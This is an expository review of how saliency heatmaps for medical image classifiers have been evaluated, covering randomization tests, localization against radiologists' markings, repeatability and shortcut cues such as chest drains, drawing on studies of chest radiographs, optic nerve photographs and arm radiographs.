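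Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, ran randomization tests on saliency maps for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They used 739 photographs of the nerve head and trained 20 networks, five for each of four architectures. For the label test, they retrained every network after changing the labels of half the training images, which counts as full randomization because it removes any relation between image and label in a two-class problem.

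To compare the maps by region, they kept the pixels above 75% of each map's maximum and calculated the share of these pixels in each of seven regions (six sectors of the optic disc and the background). The 148 test images gave 1,036 values per network, and they used Spearman correlation to compare the original network's values with the retrained network's.

All nine heatmap methods that Sigut and colleagues tested passed the weight test, with correlations of at most about 0.25. But in the label test, guided backpropagation and Score-CAM reached median correlations close to or above 0.5 on two of the four architectures, ResNet50 and Xception, and guided backpropagation went as high as 0.75. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each feature map by the network's score when given only the part of the image that the map highlights. Sigut and colleagues dropped both methods from the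 rest of their study.

Pretraining may explain why a method can pass the weight test but fail the label test. All 20 networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, and a network retrained on shuffled labels probably keeps much of that learning, including filters that respond to edges. Randomizing the weights erases all of it. A method that mostly traces edges would then give similar maps for the true and shuffled labels but a very different map for the random weights. If so, the label test can detect methods that the weight test misses, and the full chest study could have missed them by leaving it out.

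Zang, Hormel and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis based on Biomarker Activation Map*, ran both randomization tests on their own heatmap method. Their classifier uses retinal scans to identify patients whose diabetic eye disease is serious enough to refer, and it reached an AUC of 0.97. Each input has one channel from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the structure of the retina, and one from OCT angiography (OCTA), which shows blood flow. To make a map, they train a generator network to alter a referable scan until the classifier no longer classifies it as referable. The map shows where the generator changed the scan.

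The label test used new maps, made after training the classifier on random labels until it matched 95% of them. The weight test started with 11 partly randomized classifiers, but only two were usable, because most put every scan in the same class and the generator needs scans of both classes to train on. One had random weights at the output end, and the other had them only in the layers nearest the input. The last two columns below compare the directions of the edges in the two maps.

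| Classifier compared with the original | Spearman, OCTA | Spearman, OCT | SSIM, OCTA | SSIM, OCT | Edge directions, OCTA | Edge directions, OCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | −0.11 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Random weights at the output end | −0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Random weights nearest the input | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Zang and colleagues concluded that all three sets of maps differed greatly from the originals. That is fair for the OCTA channel but doubtful for the OCT channel in the last row, where the SSIM is 0.91 and the rank correlation 0.82. The OCT channel's SSIM of 0.75 for random labels is also strange, since the other two measures show almost no agreement. The OCT maps mark fluid, which often covers a small part of the scan, so the SSIM is probably high because the two maps are blank in the same places.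 Some of the change may also come from the generators, since each classifier needed a newly trained one and two generators trained on the same classifier might give different maps. The comparison does not measure that difference.

Outside diagnosis, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, tested nine methods on networks that identify from a functional MRI scan what a person was doing or feeling, such as tapping a finger or looking at faces. For the label test, they trained networks on shuffled labels for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with at most 100 for the ordinary networks. The shuffled-label networks still memorised only 94.9%, 76.0% and 84.0% of the labels on the three datasets, and their accuracy on unseen data was near chance.

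The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift SHAP changed the most, both when the labels were shuffled and when the weights were random. DeepLift SHAP compares the scan with many others from the dataset and averages the results. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation changed less. Multiplying by the input may explain this, though SmoothGrad also changed less without that multiplication. Thomas and colleagues judged each method against DeepLift rather than a fixed limit, so a method that fell short of this standard was no more sensitive than DeepLift but had not necessarily failed outright.

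Other researchers shuffle labels without looking at the maps. *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, a 2026 paper on fractures at the top of the shinbone, describes networks that memorised 99.6% of their permuted labels and then scored at chance on new patients. This was a check that no information about the answers had leaked into the test images, and the paper's Grad-CAM analysis is separate. Training the networks, the most demanding part of a label randomization test, was already done, so comparing the maps from real and shuffled labels would have taken very little more work.

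### A threshold from fifty pairs of maps

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) extended the pilot from five methods to eight and from one disease to two. *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2021, with "(Un)Trustworthiness" in the title changed to "Trustworthiness". The study tested the methods for sensitivity to random weights, localization, repeatability and reproducibility, and every method failed at least one of these four criteria.

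The new disease was pneumothorax, and its images come with outlines of the collapsed area. For pneumonia, Arun and colleagues again used the RSNA collection, but removed the radiographs labelled neither pneumonia nor normal. This made the task easier, because the network only had to separate pneumonia from a normal chest.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,675 | 14,863 |
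| Training images (with disease) | 8,646 (1,931) | 12,039 (4,870) |
| Validation images (with disease) | 961 (202) | 1,338 (541) |
| Test images (with disease) | 1,068 (246) | 1,486 (601) |
| Test AUC, Inception v3 | 0.889 | 0.936 |

They trained one Inception v3 network per disease for the randomization test. Each started from ImageNet weights with a new final layer and trained for at most 20 passes through the data, stopping early if the validation AUC had not improved for four passes. Every batch had equal numbers of images with and without the disease. They added integrated gradients (with 25 steps along the path), guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM to the pilot's five methods.

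Arun and colleagues then applied cascading randomization to each network's ten main blocks, after which both networks had an AUC of 0.5. After each step, they computed the SSIM between the new maps and the originals, using the raw maps with their positive and negative values.

How low should the SSIM go? Zero is too strict, since two maps made by the same method tend to look alike even when they show different patients. Arun and colleagues therefore took 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network and averaged their SSIM. They called this average the degradation threshold. Writing $E(x)$ for the map of image $x$ from the trained network and $E_{\text{rand}}(x)$ for the map from the fully randomized one, a method passes if

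$$\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_x\,\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E(x),\,E_{\text{rand}}(x)\big)}_{R} \;<\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{50}\sum_{\text{pairs }(a,b)}\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E(x_a),\,E(x_b)\big)}_{T}.$$

After randomization, a patient's map should be no more similar to the original than another patient's map is. An edge detector rightly fails this test because its map of a given radiograph never changes. Its $R$ is therefore 1, while maps of two different chests have an SSIM below 1.

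The rule is rather demanding in that its threshold makes no allowance for the resemblance that Adebayo and colleagues expected even from a random network. A method fails if its randomized map keeps any more of the patient's anatomy than is common to all chest radiographs.

### The verdicts

| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM, random weights | Threshold | Verdict | Pneumonia: SSIM, random weights | Threshold | Verdict |
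|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | Fail | 0.173 | 0.200 | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | Fail | 0.253 | 0.315 | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | Fail | 0.230 | 0.212 | Fail |
| Smooth integrated gradients | 0.567 | 0.501 | Fail | 0.324 | 0.600 | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | Pass | 0.369 | 0.542 | Pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | Fail | 0.723 | 0.646 | Fail |
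| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | Pass | 0.234 | 0.299 | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | Pass | 0.494 | 0.564 | Pass |

Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. The pneumothorax results were nearly the reverse of those from 2018. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed, and the plain gradient failed.

The text and the table do not quite agree about pneumonia. In the text, Arun and colleagues write that on both datasets the methods that fell below the threshold "include" Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. The table of verdicts also shows passes on pneumonia for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and smooth integrated gradients, for a total of six. The SSIM values support the table. Someone who read only the text would probably think that five methods had failed on both diseases.

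Some of the full study's results also differ from the pilot's. On pneumonia images, the plain gradient and smooth integrated gradients did not degrade in the pilot, but both passed in the full study, smooth integrated gradients by a wide margin. The two studies used the same collection and architecture and shared most of their team, but they used different measures. Grad-CAM passed and XRAI failed in both studies.

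XRAI fails most clearly. The scores can be compared on a common scale, $(R - T)/(1 - T)$, which is 0 if the randomized map is as far from the original as another patient's map, and 1 if randomization changes nothing. On pneumothorax, XRAI scores 0.50, SmoothGrad 0.37, smooth integrated gradients 0.13, integrated gradients 0.09 and the plain gradient 0.01. On pneumonia, XRAI scores 0.22 and integrated gradients 0.02. The methods that failed therefore did so by very different margins, from barely above the threshold to halfway between the threshold and no change.

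XRAI's failure fits its design, since randomizing the weights does not change the outlines of its segments. Arun and colleagues also trained a second Inception v3 network on the same images. For pneumothorax, its XRAI maps had an SSIM of 0.643 with the first network's, compared with 0.814 for the random network's maps. This makes the pneumothorax result look worse, because if the maps depended heavily on what the networks had learned, the second trained network's maps should have been more similar to the first's than the random network's were. The pneumonia maps did follow this pattern, with an SSIM of 0.836 for the second network and 0.723 for the random one.

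### How narrow the margins were

On pneumothorax, a method passed if its score was below its threshold. Grad-CAM passed with 0.430 against a threshold of 0.435, and guided backpropagation passed with 0.355 against 0.359. The plain gradient failed with 0.250 against 0.239. Each threshold is an average over 50 random pairs, so these results might change if another 50 were drawn.

I would not rely on the pass or fail results for Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or the plain gradient, because a fresh draw could reverse each of them. The standard deviation for Grad-CAM's threshold is 0.106, so the standard error of the average is about $0.106/\sqrt{50} = 0.015$, three times the margin of 0.005. If the true average is 0.435, a fresh draw would put the threshold below 0.430 about one time in three, turning the pass into a fail. The odds are about the same for guided backpropagation. For the plain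 gradient, the standard error is 0.0065, and a fresh draw would turn the fail into a pass perhaps one time in twenty.

These calculations depend on the printed standard deviations, which may not all be correct. For pneumothorax, each of the eight methods has the same standard deviation, to three decimals, in the threshold column as in the random-weights column, probably because one column was copied by mistake. For pneumonia the two columns differ, and the standard deviation for Grad-CAM's threshold is 0.137. A similar value for pneumothorax would make Grad-CAM's pass look even less secure.

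The pass/fail results for pneumonia are more reliable. Integrated gradients failed by only 0.018, but that margin is about three and a half standard errors. Grad-CAM passed with 0.369 against 0.542, so the good evidence that its maps depend on the weights of a chest radiograph network comes from the pneumonia results.

Drawing more pairs would not remove all of the chance variation, because the random weights also vary by chance. SmoothGrad's thresholds for the two diseases are nearly the same, 0.314 and 0.315, and both networks have the same architecture. But after full randomization, its SSIM is 0.565 for pneumothorax and 0.253 for pneumonia. The difference may come from the radiographs or the trained networks, or one set of random weights may have happened to produce maps closer to the originals. Randomizing each network several times would have distinguished these explanations, but Arun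 and colleagues report only one cascade for each.

Some later tests on chest radiographs have been much smaller. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*, from 2026, describes cascading randomization of Grad-CAM on only four correctly classified images per network, two with pneumonia and two without, because of the heavy computation. The maps changed visibly, but four images are too few to detect a margin like Grad-CAM's on pneumothorax.

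### When guided backpropagation passed

The verdicts depend only on the last step of the cascade, when every layer is random. This decides the verdict for guided backpropagation because, as Arun and colleagues note in their supplement, its SSIM fell below the threshold only when the bottom layer, the one nearest the input, was randomized.

Randomizing every layer of a network except the bottom one removes what it learned about pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The remaining filters detect simple patterns such as edges and came largely from ImageNet. Guided backpropagation maps from such a network still resembled the originals more than two patients' maps resemble each other. This fails the 2018 standard, which considered the whole cascade of randomization. Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax by an equally narrow margin, but the supplement does not report the same late drop for it.

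Arun and colleagues cite a theoretical study to explain this behaviour. According to the study, guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, for reasons unrelated to the network's decision. This happens because the method discards negative signals during the backward pass and because each unit connects only to a small neighbourhood of the layer below. These two features make the maps easier for people to recognise but less specific to the class. They also explain why the map keeps its structure until the bottom layer is randomized, since that layer contains the filters applied directly to the pixels.

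### Random networks that marked pneumonia better

SSIM measures how much a map changed but not whether it got worse. Arun and colleagues also used AUPRC to score the maps from the trained and random networks against the radiologists' markings. A useful method should produce less accurate maps for the random networks, which can no longer detect the disease.

On pneumothorax, six of the eight methods marked the collapsed lung better with trained weights than with random ones. SmoothGrad and smooth integrated gradients did about equally well with either. On pneumonia, only four methods did better with trained weights: the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, XRAI and guided Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation showed no significant difference, while SmoothGrad and smooth integrated gradients marked the pneumonia significantly better with random weights.

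Both of these methods had passed the randomization test on pneumonia. Their maps depended on the weights, but training made the maps worse at finding the disease. The hypothetical sign-flipped version of Grad-CAM would pass in the same way, while this result was measured on nearly 1,500 test images.

It is not clear why a random network would do better. One reason may be that the trained maps were poor to begin with, as smooth integrated gradients had the lowest localization score of all eight methods. Brightness may also play a part. Pneumonia appears as a pale patch on a dark lung, and integrated gradients with a black baseline multiply the gradient by the brightness of each pixel. With random weights, the map would then tend to be stronger over the pale patch than over the healthy lung around it. A pneumothorax is dark, so this effect would not help there, and on those images the random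 network did no better than the trained one. The brightness explanation is a guess, and it would not apply to SmoothGrad if that method averaged plain gradients without multiplying by brightness.

The trained network may also not have relied on the marked area. A network can recognise pneumonia partly from signs outside the box, such as low lung volumes or the look of an image from a portable machine, and Arun and colleagues mention both. An accurate map of such a network would score badly against the boxes, and a random network's map could score higher. AUPRC cannot distinguish this case from an inaccurate map of a network that did rely on the marked area.

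XRAI, by contrast, failed the SSIM test on both diseases, yet its maps located both more accurately with trained weights than with random ones. XRAI divides the image into the same segments with either set of weights, and those segments make up most of what SSIM compares. The weights affect only how XRAI ranks the segments, and the ranking from the trained weights evidently contained some information about where the disease was.

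## Whether the heatmaps marked the disease, 2021–2022

A heatmap can depend on a network's weights and still highlight the wrong part of the chest. Clinicians who see one beside a diagnosis will probably look for disease in the bright area, so it matters how often the disease is there. Arun and colleagues measured this for the same eight methods and the same pneumothorax and pneumonia images as in their randomization test. They conceded that saliency maps were not designed to outline disease, but clinical researchers were using them that way, and the team wanted to quantify the risk.

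### The same mask for every patient

Arun and colleagues scored each map with AUPRC, counting every pixel inside the radiologists' marking as diseased, and compared the scores with two reference points. For the lower one, they averaged all the outlines of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in the training and validation images, or all the boxes for pneumonia, and used the result as the map for every test patient. This average mask is bright where the disease tends to occur and does not depend on the patient's radiograph. The upper reference point was a network trained on the markings themselves, which the classifiers never received. For pneumothorax this was a U-Net, which outputs a value for each pixel, and for pneumonia a RetinaNet, which draws boxes and gives each one a probability.

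| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth integrated gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate | 0.404 (U-Net) | 0.596 (RetinaNet) |

Only XRAI beat the average mask. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the mask, and the other four methods were significantly worse. On pneumonia, the mask outscored every method except XRAI. Someone who knew that a patient had a pneumothorax, and where one usually occurs, could have located it about as well as most of these heatmaps without looking at the radiograph.

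The mask is a harder baseline to beat than it sounds, because it combines the pneumothorax outlines from 2,133 radiographs and the classifier was given none. A heatmap could score below the mask and still contain some information about the individual patient. But radiologists already know where a pneumothorax usually appears, so a heatmap helps them only if it adds to that knowledge.

XRAI's lead was uneven. On pneumothorax its mean score was 0.224 with a standard deviation of 0.240, so it must have located the collapsed lung well in some patients and hardly at all in many others. On pneumonia its lead was modest, and it almost vanishes when pixels are scored by the area under the ROC curve instead of AUPRC (0.890 for XRAI, 0.886 for the mask). Arun and colleagues preferred AUPRC because the ROC measure gives credit for the many healthy pixels that a map leaves dark.

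XRAI located disease best of the eight methods, but it also failed the randomization test most clearly, as its maps depended least on the trained network. It can locate disease well despite failing the test because its segments follow visible edges, and a segment with roughly the shape of the diseased area will match a radiologist's outline better than scattered pixels or a coarse blob. Training improved XRAI's localization, but a good share of its score may come from the image alone.

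### Two networks, one patient

Arun and colleagues also checked whether separately trained networks give the same map for the same patient. They compared two Inception v3 networks to test repeatability, and an Inception v3 with a DenseNet-121, the architecture of CheXNet, to test reproducibility. All the networks had similar AUCs, from 0.889 to 0.909 for pneumothorax and from 0.927 to 0.940 for pneumonia, so none of the maps came from a poor classifier.

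The team set a low threshold at an SSIM of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, and a high threshold at the agreement between two U-Nets for pneumothorax (0.976) or two RetinaNets for pneumonia (0.802). On pneumothorax, only XRAI and guided Grad-CAM passed the low threshold for repeatability, and no method passed it for reproducibility. On pneumonia, XRAI, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM passed it for both, and guided backpropagation passed it for repeatability alone. XRAI scored highest on both measures for both diseases. Its reproducibility was 0.487 on pneumothorax and 0.754 on pneumonia. Its repeatability on pneumonia, 0.836, was the only score from any method above the high threshold.

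A cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, since some methods produce fairly similar maps for any two chest images. The degradation thresholds from the randomization test are a better comparison because they measure how similar one network's maps are for two different patients.

| SSIM | Same patient, two Inception v3 networks | Two patients, one network |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.631 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.176 | 0.314 |
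| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.315 |

Two networks' maps of the same patient should be more alike than one network's maps of two different patients. XRAI easily passes this test on pneumonia, but on pneumothorax the two similarities are practically equal. SmoothGrad fails on both diseases, probably because each trained network gives its SmoothGrad maps a texture that changes little from patient to patient, and this outweighs what two networks' maps of the same patient have in common.

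As with the Alzheimer's maps, high agreement doesn't prove that the maps are good, and XRAI's fixed segments raise its score. The U-Net's score may also be inflated, because its output is probably near zero over most of the chest, so two U-Nets would match there however they marked the pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues accept that two networks need not have the same explanation, but they would like a map to be somewhat robust to retraining.

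"Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging" recommended training a detection or segmentation network when location is needed. Its results support this well. The U-Net and the RetinaNet located the disease better than every heatmap and diagnosed it at least as well as the Inception v3 classifiers. The U-Net's AUC was 0.893 against 0.889 for the classifier, and the RetinaNet's was 0.949 against 0.936. Training such networks takes more of the radiologists' time, since the U-Net learned from 1,931 outlined pneumothoraces.

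A segmentation network's diagnosis can follow directly from its map, though the map does not explain another network's diagnosis. Arun and colleagues, for example, computed the U-Net's pneumothorax score by averaging the non-zero pixel values in its output. It remains unclear why the U-Net marks a given pixel, and it could have learned to do so partly from a nearby chest tube.

### Seven methods and three radiologists

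The best network's AUPRC of 0.404 looks low, but it is hard to know how low without a human comparison. Saporta and colleagues published such a comparison in 2022 for ten findings on chest radiographs. Others have reused their outlines of these findings, called CheXlocalize. For example, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models on them in *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025).

The networks learned from CheXpert, a Stanford collection of 224,316 radiographs with image-level labels. The test set had 668 radiographs from 500 other patients. The ten findings were airspace opacity, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), edema, lung lesion, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), a widened central chest, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Saporta and colleagues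 left out pneumonia because they regard it as a clinical rather than a radiological diagnosis.

They tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion, Eigen-CAM and DeepLIFT. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients position by position. Eigen-CAM extracts the dominant pattern from the late feature maps without using the class score. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. They tried Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three architectures (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception v4), and the other four methods on DenseNet-121 only.

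Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the outlines that served as ground truth. Three others drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point of each finding. Scoring their annotations against the ground truth measures how well one group of experts matches another.

Saporta and colleagues used two measures, intersection over union and the pointing-game hit rate. To compute intersection over union, they set each heatmap's brightness cut-off with a standard procedure that splits the pixels into a bright and a dark group. They compared heatmaps with radiologists only on images where both had marked the finding, so a wrong diagnosis by the network did not count against the heatmap.

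Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally located the findings best, and Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the three radiologists.

| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | Intersection over union | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 24.0% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Lung lesion, the worst finding | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |
| Findings significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings significantly better | 2 | 0 |

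The percentages are relative, so if the radiologists averaged 0.50, Grad-CAM would average 0.38. For the nine findings other than support devices, Gosai and colleagues report absolute hit rates of 59.9% for Grad-CAM and 80.1% for radiologists. Grad-CAM is therefore clearly worse than an expert but far better than picking a square at random from an 8-by-8 grid, which would score 11.9%. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) still found a gap in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, with 0.575 for Grad-CAM on a convolutional network and 0.888 for radiologists.

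Saporta and colleagues also averaged the maps of several trained networks, and the averaged maps had higher intersection over union than a single network's maps for all ten findings. This fits the low repeatability in the earlier study, because averaging removes some of the features specific to one network.

Grad-CAM overlapped the ground truth better than the radiologists did on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation. Its lead on consolidation was 128.1%, and since overlap cannot exceed 1, the radiologists' own overlap there was at most 0.44. Radiologists often disagree about where such a shadow ends, and their best average overlap for any finding was 0.720, for cardiomegaly. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, later found that the benchmark radiologists' outlines were typically 68% as large as the ground-truth outlines, which a separate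 group drew. An outline of that size cannot score above 0.68 even if it lies entirely inside the ground truth, whereas Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas may suit the larger outlines. The hit rate does not have this problem, and on that measure Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on none of the ten findings.

### Small lesions and confident predictions

Lung lesions probably came out worst because the maps were coarse. A radiologist who reviewed them with Saporta and colleagues found them too coarse to follow a finding's shape. The Grad-CAM maps had 14 by 14 cells, stretched over images that were often 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 143 pixels wide. A square nodule 50 pixels wide fills roughly 12% of such a cell, so even a map that highlighted only the cell containing the nodule would have an intersection over union of about 0.12.

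The team then ran regressions on the size and shape of each finding. Going from the smallest to the largest finding raised Grad-CAM's intersection over union by 0.566. Going from the roundest to the most elongated lowered it by 0.425, and going from the most to the least rectangular lowered it by 0.256. The number of separate patches had no clear effect, although the radiologist had noticed that Grad-CAM often merged several into one blob. The same three features also predicted the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists, so small, irregular findings cause more trouble for Grad-CAM than for people.

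Saporta and colleagues also reported that the maps marked disease more accurately when the network was more confident. Across all findings, the rank correlation between the network's probability and the intersection over union was 0.285, and they suggested that heatmaps might be safer to use with confident positive predictions. Some of this correlation may come from the scoring. For this analysis they replaced a map with a blank one whenever the probability fell below a cut-off. A blank map scores zero on any image with disease, so low confidence could produce a low score however accurate the original map was. They did not do this for the hit rate, where higher confidence went with better localization for only four of the ten findings. The strongest correlation for a single finding, 0.734 for pneumothorax, comes from 11 cases.

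### How much position alone can score

The average mask had shown that a map can score decently by marking the usual position of a disease. Qiu turned this into a test whose baseline needs no radiologists' outlines. The method draws a box around the bright region of a heatmap and makes three copies of the same size, one shifted, one placed at random and one at the centre of the image. The heatmap passes the test for a finding if its own box overlaps the marked disease significantly more often than the best of the three copies does.

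On ChestX-ray14, the dataset used to train CheXNet, a centred box was always enough for cardiomegaly, so that finding can't be used to test a heatmap. On DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM passed for three or four of the other seven findings, depending on the overlap measure. On CheXlocalize, it passed for two of eight findings on one measure and three of ten on the other. On the first measure, its average score was slightly below that of the moved boxes.

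This result might only mean that the test is too hard, so Qiu ran it on the benchmark radiologists' outlines. The outlines passed for between four and seven findings, out of seven or eight, depending on how the boxes were drawn and which group counted as the truth. This range slightly overlaps Grad-CAM's on the other collection, but on the same images the radiologists did better in every version of the comparison.

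### When an accurate map misses the disease

A heatmap that misses the disease may still be an accurate explanation of the diagnosis, because the network may not have relied on the disease. For chest radiographs, there is good reason to doubt that it did.

Chest drains are the best-documented example of a shortcut. According to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), most of the pneumothorax images in one large collection contain a drain, and a classifier did far worse on the patients without one. Those patients matter most because they have not yet been treated. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks were consistently more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the disease. The collection that Arun and colleagues used for pneumothorax also contains drains, and *Prevalence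 calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes experiments on this shortcut using images from that collection.

Arun and colleagues list the chest tube, a cue for a collapsed lung, among their study's limitations because much of the tube lies outside the lung's outline. They also mention the look of an image from a portable machine, a cue that no heatmap could mark properly because it has no particular place in the image.

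Suppose a radiograph has 100 cells. A pneumothorax covers 10 of them and a chest tube covers 5, and they overlap in one cell. If the network relies only on the tube, an accurate heatmap highlights the 5 tube cells, and its intersection over union with the disease is 1/14, or 0.07. A useless method that always highlights the same 12 cells at the top of the lung, 8 of which are diseased here, scores 8/14, or 0.57. Ranking the methods by localization would put the useless one first.

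Saporta and colleagues also recognized that, in their own results, the match between a map and the disease depended on two unknowns: what the network relied on and whether the saliency method showed it correctly.

| | Accurate method | Inaccurate method |
|---|---|---|
| Network relied on the disease | Good match | Usually a poor match |
| Network relied on something else | Poor match | Usually a poor match, sometimes a good one |

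Three of the four combinations of network and map usually give a poor match, and the score can't distinguish them. The researchers worried most that people would reject a sound network because of a bad map. For a hospital, the good match at bottom right seems at least as dangerous, because the heatmap would appear to support a diagnosis that the network based on a drain.

The drain cannot explain every low score. Arun and colleagues computed all eight kinds of map from the same pneumothorax network, and the scores ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. The methods measure somewhat different things, but maps that differ this much can hardly all be faithful accounts of the same decision. Lung lesions have no obvious counterpart to the drain, so the coarse grid is a more likely cause of the poor match there.

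In Saporta and colleagues' study, the network recognised support devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time, compared with over 90% for radiologists. The network may have recognised some of these patients by the look of a portable X-ray rather than by the device. But if Grad-CAM often misses a tube when the tube is the finding, it can't be relied on to reveal that a network is using a tube to diagnose pneumothorax.

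High scores are no better as evidence of faithfulness, because a method can locate disease without any connection to the classifier. Gosai and colleagues told GPT-5 which finding was present and asked for the grid square that showed it best, and it chose correctly 49.7% of the time. GPT-4 scored higher than Grad-CAM on the widened central chest, 92.3% to 81.8%. Neither GPT model had access to the classifier, so their answers could not reflect its reasoning.

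Qiu built a more direct example, a map that marks each patch of a radiograph by how unusual it is compared with the same patch in 1,000 others. The map uses neither disease labels nor the classifier. On ChestX-ray14 it scored 0.504 for localization, between class activation maps at 0.484 and Grad-CAM at 0.533. Multiplying it by a class activation map gave the highest score, 0.598. Qiu then covered patches of the radiograph one at a time and compared the changes in the classifier's output with each map. By that test, the combined map was less faithful to the classifier than either Grad-CAM or the plain class activation map.

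A localization score is good evidence of whether a reader who follows the bright area will find the disease, provided the map also beats a baseline such as the average mask. A low score is reason enough not to use the map to locate disease, whatever the cause. Finding out what the network relied on takes a different kind of test, in which researchers change the image and observe the output, as Qiu did. Drain labels allow another check. If reliance on drains explains the low pneumothorax scores, the heatmaps should match the disease better in correctly diagnosed patients without a drain.

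## Tests on other images and why verdicts disagreed, 2022–2025

Until 2021, most of the evidence about weight randomization on medical images came from one team's work on chest radiographs. Other groups then ran the test on radiographs of arms and hands, photographs of the optic nerve and ultrasound scans of the lower back. They often disagreed about the same heatmap methods, and one group reversed several of its own verdicts between a conference abstract and the published paper. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how they ran the test, especially in how they measured the similarity of two maps.

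### Arm and hand radiographs

At a 2022 conference, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues presented *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, which applied the chest study's four criteria to MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 radiographs of the arm and hand. They trained an Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121 to tell abnormal images from normal ones and held back 1,276 images for testing, half of them abnormal. Three musculoskeletal radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities, which included fractures, metal implants and arthritis. A pixel counted as abnormal if at least two of them had marked it. The team tested six of the chest study's eight methods, leaving out guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM.

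The full paper, *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, followed in 2024 and compared the methods with the radiologists.

| | Lowest score | Highest score | Average radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization (AUPRC) | 0.438, SmoothGrad | 0.590, XRAI | 0.816 |
| Repeatability (intersection over union) | 0.427, SmoothGrad | 0.551, integrated gradients | 0.613 |
| Reproducibility (intersection over union) | 0.250, SmoothGrad | 0.502, XRAI | 0.613 |

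All six methods performed worse than the radiologists on all three measures. As on chest radiographs, XRAI located the abnormalities best. In the conference abstract, the team had scored localization by area under the ROC curve, a more lenient measure, and called the scores of 0.755 to 0.863 reasonable.

The weight randomization results changed more. In 2022, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and smooth integrated gradients passed, while Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and XRAI failed. In 2024, every method passed except smooth integrated gradients, so only two of the six verdicts stayed the same.

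Venkatesh and colleagues do not explain the change in either abstract. They used the same collection of images and list of methods, so the cause must be in the procedure. The similarity measure may have changed. The chest study compared maps by SSIM, but the 2024 abstract gives repeatability as intersection over union, which counts only the brightest part of each map. If the team also switched measures for the randomization test, the two sets of verdicts are not directly comparable. Chance could also explain the change, because several verdicts on chest radiographs rested on margins so small that a new draw of random weights or image pairs could have reversed them.

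No method met all four criteria in either year. Integrated gradients came closest in 2022, passing the weight test, repeatability and reproducibility, so it must have failed on localization.

### Optic nerve photographs, sector by sector

In their glaucoma study, Sigut and colleagues replaced all the weights of each network at once and compared the maps region by region instead of pixel by pixel. These two choices help explain why all nine methods passed the weight test. The researchers set no cut-off in advance and judged the highest correlation, about 0.25, to be low.

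They then compared other correlations with 0.25, and one of these comparisons weakens the result. For VGG19 and Inception v3, two of the four architectures, maps from separately trained networks had median correlations between 0 and 0.25. Maps from two networks that had both learned to recognise glaucoma often agreed no better than maps from a trained network and a random one. A low correlation after randomization therefore doesn't show that the maps reflect what the networks learned about glaucoma, because retraining a network for the same task changes its maps about as much. The other two architectures, ResNet50 and Xception, had higher correlations, some above 0.5.

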